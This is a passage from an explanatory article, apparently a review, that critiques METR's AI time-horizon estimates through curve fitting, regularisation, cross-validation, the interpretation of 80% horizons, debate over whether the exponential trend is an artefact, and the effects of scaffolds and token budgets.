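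This change made a substantial difference only for Claude Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon is closest to the longest tasks in the suite. The failures really happened, so the change isn't a correction. But a slip on a five-minute task is little evidence of whether an AI model can do a 12-hour one, so a method in which such slips add three hours to the horizon is hard to defend.

### The regularisation mistake

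Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's analysis flattened every curve further. The fit didn't simply look for the most probable curve. It maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to all the results. Subtracting β² penalises steep curves, so the fit chose a smaller β than the data justified. On 3 March METR replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

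The mistake lowered 80% horizons for all AI models, but its effect on 50% horizons depended on how strong the AI model was. Strong AI models got longer 50% horizons, for the reason given above, and weak ones got shorter ones. A weak AI model fails most of the long tasks, and a flatter curve predicts too many successes on them. To keep total predicted successes right, the curve must predict fewer successes on short tasks, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 50% horizons of AI models in between changed less.

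Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. METR first listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, then revised this to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The mistake also made the trend slightly too steep, because it shortened weak AI models' horizons and lengthened strong ones'. In the six-model example, restoring Claude Opus 4.6's earlier horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes shortens the doubling time from 144 to 141 days, or from 109 to 103 days if GPT-4 is excluded.

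In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tried different strengths of this penalty and found that the trend was not sensitive to them. That was a reasonable conclusion at the time, when the longest horizon was under two hours and the suite had many tasks both shorter and longer than that. The penalty's strength began to matter when horizons approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so the 2025 check doesn't guarantee that the trend is still robust.

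### Other curves

Barry also replaced the logistic curve, or the way METR fits it, with a range of alternatives:

| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | All AI models share one β |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies every predicted success probability by 0.995, so even a trivial task has a 1-in-200 chance of failure |
| Beta-binomial | Adds to the ceiling a success probability that varies between tasks of the same length, so runs on one task tend to agree |
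| Cauchy | Uses a curve that approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull | Treats a failed task like a death in a survival study |
| Least squares | Minimises the squared distance between predicted and observed success rates |
| Local regression | Fits a line around each task length, giving nearby tasks more weight |
| Monotone spline, isotonic regression | Assume only that success never rises with task length |
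| Rolling average | Averages the success rates of all tasks within a factor of two in length |

Most of these alternatives penalize surprising failures less. For example, where the logistic curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, a Cauchy curve with the same h and β predicts about 95%, so a failure there adds 3.1 to the log loss instead of 6.9.

The Weibull curve comes from Hamilton (2026), who fitted it to METR's data for frontier AI models. It extends a simpler idea, which the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested as a default, that an AI model has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human work. A constant failure rate gives

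p = 2^(−t/h)

which implies that the 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the factor is ten. The Weibull curve adds a parameter κ:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task gets longer. A factor of ten between the horizons corresponds to a κ of about 0.5, so the failure rate halves each time the length quadruples. Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis as evidence against a constant failure rate.

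Hamilton interprets a falling failure rate as a sign of robustness, since it means that an AI model becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked without failing. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task is constant, because the long tasks that an AI model completes are mostly the easy ones. The shape of the curve alone can't show which explanation is right.

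For Claude Opus 4.6, Barry's alternatives gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Other AI models generally varied less. Undoing Barry's correction for noise in the task lengths gives approximate horizons for four of the curves:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
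| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic with fixed slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 96 minutes |

For recent AI models, reasonable alternative curves mostly lower the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raise the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. METR's published 50% horizons for these models are therefore near the top of the plausible range, though the alternative estimates generally fall within METR's very wide confidence intervals.

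The effect on the trend is smaller. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 8 hours 20 minutes in the six-model example, the doubling time would be 149 days instead of 144. Without GPT-4, the same change would raise the doubling time from 109 days to 124.

### One slope for all AI models

Barry compared the alternatives by cross-validation. For each AI model, he removed all its results on one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. He repeated this for every family. Removing whole families keeps near-copies of a task out of the data used to predict its results.

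The logistic curve with a fixed slope predicted best, both by squared error and by the logarithmic loss described above. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did about equally well. Barry had also tried moving each AI model's slope part of the way towards the average. The further he moved them, the better the predictions were, and they were best when all the slopes were the same.

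METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope reliably for each AI model, so errors in the estimates do more harm than ignoring any real differences between the slopes. For example, a few failures on short tasks strongly affect the estimated slope for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' true slopes may still differ.

A shared slope also makes every AI model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon. That fraction is about a fifth with the β of roughly 0.84 that Barry's results imply. The 50% and 80% horizons must then have the same doubling time, so the 80% horizons add no evidence about the trend.

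The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. Claude Opus 4.6's 99% horizon would be about 19 seconds with METR's separate slope for the model and about two minutes with the fixed slope. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says on its tracker page that they would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and the choice of method.

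Cross-validation averages prediction error over all AI models and tasks, and most tasks are much shorter or longer than any particular model's horizon. A curve can therefore predict well overall and still cross 50% success at the wrong task length. Cross-validation also can't test the curve on tasks longer than 30 hours, because there are no results to leave out.

### Are longer tasks always harder for AI?

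METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. So do the alternatives that keep a set formula, such as the fixed-slope and Cauchy curves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They reanalysed METR's public results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, replacing the logarithm of task length with a function f that they estimated from the data:

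log(p/(1 − p)) = a − β × f(log t)

Here a is the AI model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f(log t) is log t, this is the logistic curve with a fixed slope, where a equals β × log h. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces that can never fall as tasks get longer. All AI models share the same f and β. Barry had also tried a monotone spline, but he fitted one to each AI model separately. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably why it didn't beat the fixed slope.

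They fitted two versions. Model 1 uses the formula as it stands. Model 2 adds the main reasons why tasks of the same length differ in difficulty:

difficulty = f(log t) + family deviation + task deviation

The family deviation makes related tasks similarly hard, and the task deviation allows each task to be harder or easier than others in its family. The spread of both deviations can vary with task length. Model 2 also allows repeated runs of one AI model on one task to be correlated, because an AI model tends either to be able to do a task or not. If runs were independent, the fixed-slope curve would predict that all runs give the same result for about 60% of the pairs of AI model and task, but they did so for 83%. Six runs of one AI model on the same task therefore provide much less information than six independent runs, so Model 2 gives repeated runs less weight.

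To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions. They combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, giving 12 measures. Two of the scores are the ones Barry used. The other two evaluate the estimated horizons directly. At the 50% level, this means deducting half a point for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and for each success on a longer one. This score depends only on where the curve crosses 50%, so it avoids the main weakness of the earlier cross-validation.

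The fixed slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12 measures, so Nguyen and Fithian used it as their baseline. Both of their versions beat the baseline on all 12. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes from pooling all 26. The 12 measures also overlap heavily because they score the same predictions on the same tasks, so they aren't 12 independent confirmations.

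For the strongest AI models, Model 1, Model 2 and the fixed-slope curve are nearly the same, so a more flexible f doesn't reproduce the longer horizons that METR gets by fitting separate slopes for AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Together with Barry's results, this is fairly good evidence that METR's published horizon for Opus 4.6 is too long.

### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

The estimated f is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI, although the longest take people 15 times as long as the shortest. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. An AI model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than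 one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed on a task of any given length.

Kwa and colleagues had noticed a related irregularity in 2025, a sudden drop in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. A single logistic curve can't follow a sudden drop and then a flat stretch, so it smooths over both.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat region. They assume that the human times are meaningful and accurate, and ask only how well those times predict difficulty for AI. One possible cause of the flat region is that reading instructions takes up a large part of the recorded time on METR's short tasks. The difference in length between two such tasks may then come partly from their instructions, which could matter little to an AI model.

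A horizon is hard to measure when an AI model's success rate changes little with task length. Suppose the rate falls from 52% on 3-minute tasks to 47% on 30-minute tasks. Lowering every success rate by two percentage points would put the horizon at 3 minutes, and raising every one by two points would put it at 19 minutes. Some of the new estimates for such AI models lie outside METR's 95% intervals, because those intervals assume that the logistic curve is right.

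This matters for the recent trend because GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, is in the flat region, and trend lines that begin in 2023 depend heavily on GPT-4. The slow growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4o also happened in this region, so the size of the 2024 bend, measured in horizons, depends on the choice of curve too.

### Horizons as a measure of ability

Ability, the quantity a in the formula, is less sensitive to this problem because it depends on an AI model's results on all tasks, and only a small part of the suite's range is flat. Ability has no natural unit, so Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from Model 2 to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, adjusting only a starting point and a scale. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, and were visibly closer to them than Model 2's horizons were.

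The R² is this high partly because the horizons span a wide range. If they have a standard deviation of three doublings, an R² of 0.996 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.2 doublings, or 14%. That is still small compared with the uncertainty of any single horizon.

METR's logistic curve thus seems to measure general ability well, even where it misjudges the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. For the AI models of 2023 and early 2024, METR's horizons may be better read as ability scores expressed in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f is not linear, the estimates should not be called time horizons, although they may still be a valuable measure of ability.

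This is good news for the trend. Because the abilities are so close to METR's horizons, a straight line or a bend in one series should also appear in the other. If so, the flat region can't be the whole explanation for the faster growth since 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth itself, and point out that their fits never use the release dates. (Whether METR's method could create a straight line by itself is a separate question.)

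Their result does make extrapolation less certain. There is no reason for f to stay close to a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If f flattens again, AI models could go quickly from 40-hour to 160-hour horizons with little improvement in ability. If it steepens, the same improvement in ability would add much less to the horizon. Checks on METR's straight-line version of f would not reveal either change, and estimating f at those lengths requires results on longer tasks.

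### What does an 80% horizon mean?

Tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that "80% horizon" can mean two things. An 80% horizon of one hour could mean that the AI model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a one-hour task of average difficulty, or that it succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks chosen at random. Jonas Moss calls the first the typical horizon and the second the marginal horizon in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

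The two meanings differ because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose an AI model has a 99% chance of completing an easy one-hour task, an 80% chance on an average one and a 20% chance on a hard one. Its chance on a random one of the three is 66%, because the hard task lowers the average far more than the easy one raises it. To reach 80% on random tasks, the model needs tasks shorter than an hour. At a 50% success rate the gains and losses cancel, so the two meanings agree.

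Moss estimated both horizons with the Bayesian fit described earlier. The second column uses the newest AI model in the first version of the analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5:

| 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newest AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Moss, typical task | 21 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| METR | 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Moss, random task | 0.8 minutes | about 5 minutes |

Moss considers the marginal horizon the one that matters in practice, since users rarely know in advance whether a task is hard for its length. Moss therefore concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstate current capability by about an order of magnitude. This conclusion assumed that METR's figures describe a typical task.

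Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, easy and hard, without estimating an average task of a given length. The variation in difficulty therefore flattens METR's curve, which already lowers the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure is not the typical horizon, but doubted that it is the marginal horizon, because METR doesn't explicitly average over the variation in difficulty.

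A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right target. But his own Bayesian version gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. He suggested that Moss's figures are so low partly because the fit includes tasks whose human times are only estimates. Errors in those times look like extra variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon.

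A rough calculation also supports METR. Moss's typical 80% horizons are about a third of METR's 50% horizons, and one standard deviation of difficulty in Moss's fit equals a 4.7-fold difference in task length. If difficulty varies by that much around a curve that steep, the 50% horizon is about 5.6 times the marginal 80% horizon, within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found with the logistic curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of about 11 minutes, close to METR's 15 minutes and far from Moss's 0.8 minutes.

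The variation in difficulty therefore can't explain Moss's result on its own. Moss's statistical model also gives each task its own slope, and tasks with shallow slopes could keep the average success rate below 80% even at very short lengths. That may account for the rest of the gap, but the result would then depend on how success curves behave far from the horizon, where METR's results are also fragile. Moss acknowledged that one recorded time per task contains little information, so prior assumptions largely determine 80% horizons.

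Most of Barry's alternatives raise the 80% horizon. Together with the other evidence, this suggests that METR's 80% horizons for recent AI models are more likely to be somewhat too short than ten times too long. The choice between the two meanings mostly shifts the level of the trend and barely changes the doubling time. Even Moss's gap of about 4.5 doublings delays the projected date of a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months on the exponential trend, from February 2029 to October 2030.

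## Does the method itself produce the straight line?

The exponential trend survives almost every change to the success curve. Some critics suspect that this is because METR's method would turn any steady improvement into an exponential. In *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel wrote that the trend "pops out almost tautologically" from the logistic fit. The argument has three premises:

1. METR's suite has roughly as many tasks in each doubling of length, from one second to 30 hours.
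2. AI models' average scores on the suite rise by roughly the same number of points each year.
3. The logistic fit turns equal gains in score into equal percentage gains in horizon.

If all three are true, the horizon must grow exponentially. The critics conclude that this growth comes from the conversion and is not a finding about AI.

To support this, Goel estimated each AI model's horizon using only its average accuracy and the task lengths, with β fixed at 0.7 for every model. The estimates reproduced METR's trend. He did not use any data on which tasks a model had passed, so two models with the same average accuracy would have got the same horizon even if one passed only the short tasks and the other only the long ones.

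### From scores to minutes

The range from one second to 30 hours is 16.7 doublings. If the tasks are evenly spread over those doublings and an AI model passes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, each doubling of the horizon adds 1/16.7 of the tasks, or 6 points, to its score:

score = log₂(h / 1 second) / 16.7

Gregory Lewis found the same rate in METR's real results, about 6 points per doubling, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). A commenter on Goel's post gave scores of 66% for o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The TH1 horizon rose from 94 to 289 minutes between those two models, so the score rose 5.6 points per doubling. The commenter said a plot of the scores would make 2025 look like a year of heavy investment for another 10%.

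Scores and horizons therefore contain nearly the same information. This is normal in item response theory, where the number of correct answers determines the estimated ability if every candidate answers every question and all the success curves are equally steep. METR fits a separate slope for each AI model, so its horizons also depend a little on which tasks the model passed.

It doesn't follow that the exponential is an artefact, because the score depends on the mix of task lengths and the horizon, ideally, does not. Suppose METR had instead built a suite with one task at every whole hour from 1 to 30. The table uses the same simplification as the formula above:

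| AI model | Horizon | Score with lengths spread evenly over doublings | Score with one task per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 46% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 71% | 3% |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 77% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 82% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 85% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 92% | 40% |

On the hourly suite, scores grow exponentially. The first premise therefore explains why METR's scores rise in a roughly straight line, but not why the horizons grow exponentially. The hourly suite would be useless for measuring GPT-4, which is a good reason to spread task lengths over doublings. In the comments, one of the original paper's authors said that the lengths need to span many orders of magnitude but don't need to be exactly evenly spread.

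Human completion times also constrain the conversion from points to minutes, since METR timed people on most of the tasks. If the hardest tasks had taken people 20 minutes instead of 20 hours, the same scores would have given much shorter horizons and a much longer doubling time.

### The logistic curve isn't essential

In reply to Goel, a METR staff member replaced the logistic curve with a straight line fitted to success rates against the logarithm of task length. Some of these fits were very bad and the error bars were huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially. The commenter who avoided assuming any curve had estimated the success rate near each task length on a fine grid, kept every length where a 50% rate was consistent with the data, and used the median of those lengths as the horizon. The trend was similar. METR's own alternative curves changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6,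 the most sensitive case, by only a factor of about 1.5.

An even simpler method fits no curve. If an AI model scores 60%, its horizon is the length that exceeds 60% of the tasks. All these methods give similar answers because the results limit the possible estimates. For example, if a model passes nearly all ten-minute tasks and fails nearly all 40-minute tasks, any sensible estimate lies between 10 and 40 minutes. METR's horizons run from two seconds to 12 hours, a factor of over 20,000, so differences within such a range barely affect the trend. Goel accepted this and wrote that he was "updating toward the logistic fit not mattering".

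Another commenter instead blamed the logarithm, arguing that it is circular to assume that log time is the natural scale and then find steady progress on it. But taking logarithms affects only where between 10 and 40 minutes the estimate falls. The midpoint is 20 minutes on a logarithmic scale and 25 on an ordinary one.

The second premise, steady gains in score, is a fact about AI models and doesn't come from the method. The fit that estimates each model's horizon doesn't use release dates, which is why Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical". If GPT-3 had come out in 2025, it would have the same horizon, but the trend line would look very different.

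Goel claimed that a new AI model is almost certain to continue the trend if it solves one more task. A commenter objected that this depends on when the model does so. Solving one more of the 170 tasks raises a model's score by 0.6 percentage points, which lengthens its horizon by about 7%. The trend line doubles every 207 days, so it rises by 7% in 20 days. A model released six months after the previous record-setter therefore needs to solve about nine more tasks to stay on the line.

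### What would have broken the line

Goel asked what data would have contradicted the trend, and guessed that it would take a period of months in which AI models made no progress. Progress did slow between March 2023 and May 2024, when the horizon doubled at most about once, although a 207-day doubling time would have given two doublings. If AI models had stayed at their May 2024 level through 2025, the method would have shown a plateau.

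Growth by a fixed number of minutes per year would also have been visible. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an average of about 18 minutes a year. If it had risen by 18 minutes every year, the formula above would give a score that jumps from 6% to 60% in the first year and gains only 16 more points in the next five. GPT-3, which came out more than a year after GPT-2, would have had a horizon of over 20 minutes, but it failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task.

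The method would also have failed if human time didn't predict AI success. A commenter gave the example of a calculator, which gets a multiplication right as long as the answer fits on its display. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a one-digit number takes a person nine small multiplications, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25, but the answers are about equally long. The calculator's "horizon" in human minutes would therefore mean little.

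Something similar has happened with AI models. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs, each with the price a client paid. The price should roughly track the hours of work, but OpenAI found that it didn't correlate with an AI model's success rate. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) leaves this unexplained. A success curve fitted to such data is nearly flat, so where it crosses 50% is mostly chance.

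### How well does length predict success?

Goel doubted that length predicts success on METR's suite either, except among the one-step SWAA tasks. He thought the longer tasks alone would give an almost vertical line with a very low R², the share of variation in success rates that length explains.

Kwa and colleagues reported an R² of 0.83. When a commenter removed SWAA, it fell to 0.51, while the slope barely changed. With HCAST alone, the R² was 0.48. The commenter suggested two reasons why the plot had misled Goel. Many of the points for long tasks overlap in the bottom right corner, so they look less important than they are. People also tend to look for a line close to the points in every direction, whereas regression minimises only the vertical distances.

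The lower R² without SWAA isn't a result of fitting a straight line to curved data. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures only how consistently success falls as length rises, was −0.90 with SWAA and −0.71 without it. Squaring these gives 0.82 and 0.50, nearly the same as the R² values.

One of the paper's authors attributed the fall to the narrower range of task lengths. The formula for a straight-line fit shows how large this effect is:

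R² = b²V / (b²V + s²)

Here b is the slope, V is the variance of the logarithm of task length, and s² is the variation in success that length doesn't explain. If b and s² stay the same, R² can be 0.83 with SWAA and 0.51 without it only if V is about five times as large with SWAA. We'd expect a similar ratio from the task lengths. Suppose the SWAA tasks are typically nine doublings shorter than the others (five seconds against 45 minutes), and the others have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings. Including SWAA then makes V nearly four times as large, and the predicted R² without SWAA is about 0.56, so the narrower range of lengths explains most of the fall.

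The author added that METR built SWAA partly for this purpose, and that adding the short tasks would have lowered R² if AI models had not been better at tasks that take people less time. This is true, but adding them tests only whether one-step tasks are easier than much longer ones. Two distant groups of tasks can produce a high R² even if length makes no difference within either group. The longer tasks alone provide more relevant evidence. Their rank correlation of −0.71 is fairly strong but leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

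This variation makes individual horizons uncertain, especially at lengths where the suite has few tasks, such as the one-to-four-hour range, which has 14. It can't create a rising trend, because every AI model attempts the same tasks.

### Could the method have produced the bend?

Lewis makes a narrower version of the artefact argument, about the acceleration in 2024. When he plotted log horizon against score, the line had a slight kink at about 25%, where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. Scores also started to rise faster over time at about this point.

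He suggests that HCAST separates strong AI models from weak ones more sharply than SWAA does. An HCAST task is like a chain of single steps that all have to succeed. If an AI model's reliability per step rises from 95% to 98%, its score on one-step tasks rises by three percentage points, but its probability of success on 20-step tasks rises from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 67% (0.98²⁰). Steady progress in reliability would then look slow on SWAA and fast on HCAST.

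The mechanism is plausible, but the dates don't fit well. GPT-3.5 already passed 95% of the SWAA tasks, and GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was several times longer than the longest SWAA task, but the speed-up came a year later. METR's trend lines since 2023 and since 2024 both start beyond the point where the two sets of tasks meet, yet the doubling time on TH1.1 is 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The join between the two sets of tasks could explain part of the difference between the years before and after GPT-4, but probably little of the change in 2024.

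### Horizons and capability

Lewis's main argument is about what the vertical axis measures. To say that something is growing exponentially, we need a scale with equal units and a true zero, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability or for most human abilities. Temperature in Celsius has equal units, but its zero is arbitrary, so 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C. The Kelvin scale also has a true zero. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not 50% better.

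Horizons are measured in minutes, so they have equal units and a true zero. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post Lewis draws on, Vaintrob makes a similar complaint about benchmark scores but counts METR's horizons among the more natural measures for this reason. (Vaintrob discloses a friendship with Ben West, a lead author of METR's paper.) Lewis accepts that the minutes are real but objects to treating capability as proportional to them.

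Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes in the figures he uses, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 719 minutes. The 426-minute difference is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that the example may be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. But the problem is general, because each doubling in an exponential series adds as much as all the growth before it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who scores 70% on METR's suite would be about ten times as capable as one who scores 50%.

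Lewis thinks the exponential comes from how long people take over tasks:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

The time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder relative to their ability. Psychologists who study response times find patterns like this, and METR's own baseline times also vary by multiples. If this relationship holds, a steady increase in the difficulty of tasks AI can handle is the same improvement as exponential growth in its time horizon.

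The METR author who replied to Goel's critics describes much the same relationship. A task one level more complex usually consists of several tasks from the level below, such as driving to the store, shopping and driving back for a grocery trip, so the time a human needs multiplies with each level. He also doesn't expect an AI model with twice the horizon to feel twice as good. Its user would step in half as often but have about twice as much code to understand each time, and he wouldn't be surprised if the user worked only 1.2 times as fast.

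The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than about which unit should be called "capability". The choice of unit can change the shape of the curve. In METR's success curve, the natural measure of ability is β × log h, the scale on which Nguyen and Fithian's estimates almost match METR's horizons. If the horizon doubles every seven months, ability on this scale rises in a straight line. A reader of Lewis's post pointed out that a straight line on such a scale also means that the odds of success grow exponentially. All of these descriptions fit the same passes and failures, so no statistical test on those results can show which one is capability.

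The statistics do support the claim that horizons on METR's software tasks have grown roughly exponentially, although *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that somewhat faster growth fits recent data about equally well. The growth in horizons is enough to estimate when the trend would reach one month, because both are measured in hours of human work. Claiming that AI capability itself grows exponentially also requires assuming that twice the human time means twice the capability, which METR's data can't test.

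## How much do scaffolds, effort and scoring rules change a horizon?

METR estimates the horizons in its trend from the passes and failures of AI models working inside scaffolds, so each horizon describes a model and its scaffold together. The same model might pass more tasks with a different scaffold, more preparation or a larger budget.

METR chooses the scaffold separately for each AI model. According to its tracker page, staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, pick a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures, then run the full suite. For most models in the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used a basic scaffold called Modular, in which the model proposes one command at a time. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, so the researchers gave them more elaborate scaffolds. In o1's scaffold, Triframe, the model writes a plan, proposes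 three commands that follow it and three that ignore it, and rates all six. Triframe then runs the highest-rated command.

### The same tasks on two evaluation systems

In January 2026 METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Prompts and scaffolds changed along with it. To measure the effect, METR compared five AI models on the TH1 tasks under both systems (95% intervals in brackets):

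| AI model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (29 to 94) | 59 minutes (27 to 114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes (49 to 171) | 78 minutes (39 to 150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes (56 to 247) | 164 minutes (71 to 437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (104 to 1,285) | 270 minutes (106 to 1,258) | −7% |

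Some horizons rise and others fall, but the slope still changes. A line through these five models has a doubling time of 122 days with the Vivaria horizons and 105 days with the Inspect horizons. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, the oldest of the five. Replacing only its horizon with the Inspect one shortens the doubling time to 108 days.

The intervals overlap heavily, but they describe how results might vary with a new set of tasks, and both systems ran the same tasks. METR therefore also used paired t-tests, which compare a model's success rates task by task so that differences in difficulty cancel out. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR reports no such difference for the three Claude models, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third. A handful of runs can evidently shift a horizon of two or three hours by that much.

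The same test, applied to individual tasks, found a significant difference on only three. Vivaria gave the higher score on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31. If the two systems were equivalent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, or more often if results on related tasks are correlated. METR attributes the imbalance to GPT-4o and o3, and found no systematic pattern in the tasks with the largest differences.

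On the new suite, horizons were nearly the same under Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o had a horizon of 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56 and 57, and o3 116 and 119. This supports METR's view that the software change explains only a small part of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1. The comparison covers only three models, though, none newer than o3.

### Uneven effort

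Kwa and colleagues say elicitation can make a very large difference to performance, and they describe their horizons as a reasonable lower bound. They spent two to three engineer-weeks each on elicitation for o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave all the other models the same scaffolding, with at most minor changes.

This unevenness barely affects the long-run trend. If the extra work made those two horizons 50% longer, removing that advantage would lengthen the doubling time only from 207 days to about 211. The change is small because the line is fitted to 12 models, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 largely determine its slope.

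A gradual change in how much help AI models need could matter more. GPT-3 often failed to write a valid command even with explicit instructions, and GPT-4o sometimes wrote a program one line at a time, whereas o1-preview edited files without trouble. If such problems kept early models well below their potential but have little effect on recent ones, part of the measured growth comes from the problems becoming less severe. Kwa and colleagues didn't measure how much they reduced each model's performance.

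### Commercial coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, tuned for their own models. METR's scaffolds are general-purpose, so its horizons for recent models could be too short. In February, METR (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared the results with existing measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop like Modular, and of GPT-5 in Triframe.

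Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors METR's scaffold. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the share would have to be below 2.5% or above 97.5%. Earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. People mostly use these products interactively, but METR's tasks have no user, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its initial plan after getting a poor result, or used up a limited number of queries without printing the answers. METR also warns that its adaptation of both products was still rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a model trained for Codex, might do much better in it, though probably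 not by more than a factor of two.

A commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes a general consensus that OpenAI's GPT models do better in Codex than in other scaffolds. METR made its February comparison before it measured GPT-5.4, so the comparison can't show whether this holds for that model.

Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed:

- Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) paired results from public leaderboards. Specialised scaffolds beat generic ones in 34 of 36 pairs, mostly by 20 to 50 percentage points.
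- *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates for the same AI model differed by at most eight points between scaffolds. Only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per solved task.

Many of the specialised scaffolds in the first comparison were written for the benchmark they were tested on, and the generic group includes plain prompting. Kwa and colleagues excluded task-specific scaffolding, so the second comparison is closer to METR's situation.

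On METR's suite, however, six points of average success correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so even an eight-point gap would change it by a factor of about 2.5. A difference in pass rates too small to be statistically significant can still change a model's estimated horizon a lot.

### Token budgets

An AI model can also fail because it runs out of tokens. Kwa and colleagues plotted success rates against spending and found that every model did better with more tokens, but most plateaued far below their token limit. They had no cost data for o3.

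In the February comparison, METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. Opus 4.5 showed less of a plateau in Claude Code, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed. This is good evidence that the original budget wasn't limiting Opus 4.5, but it doesn't cover models that can work usefully for much longer.

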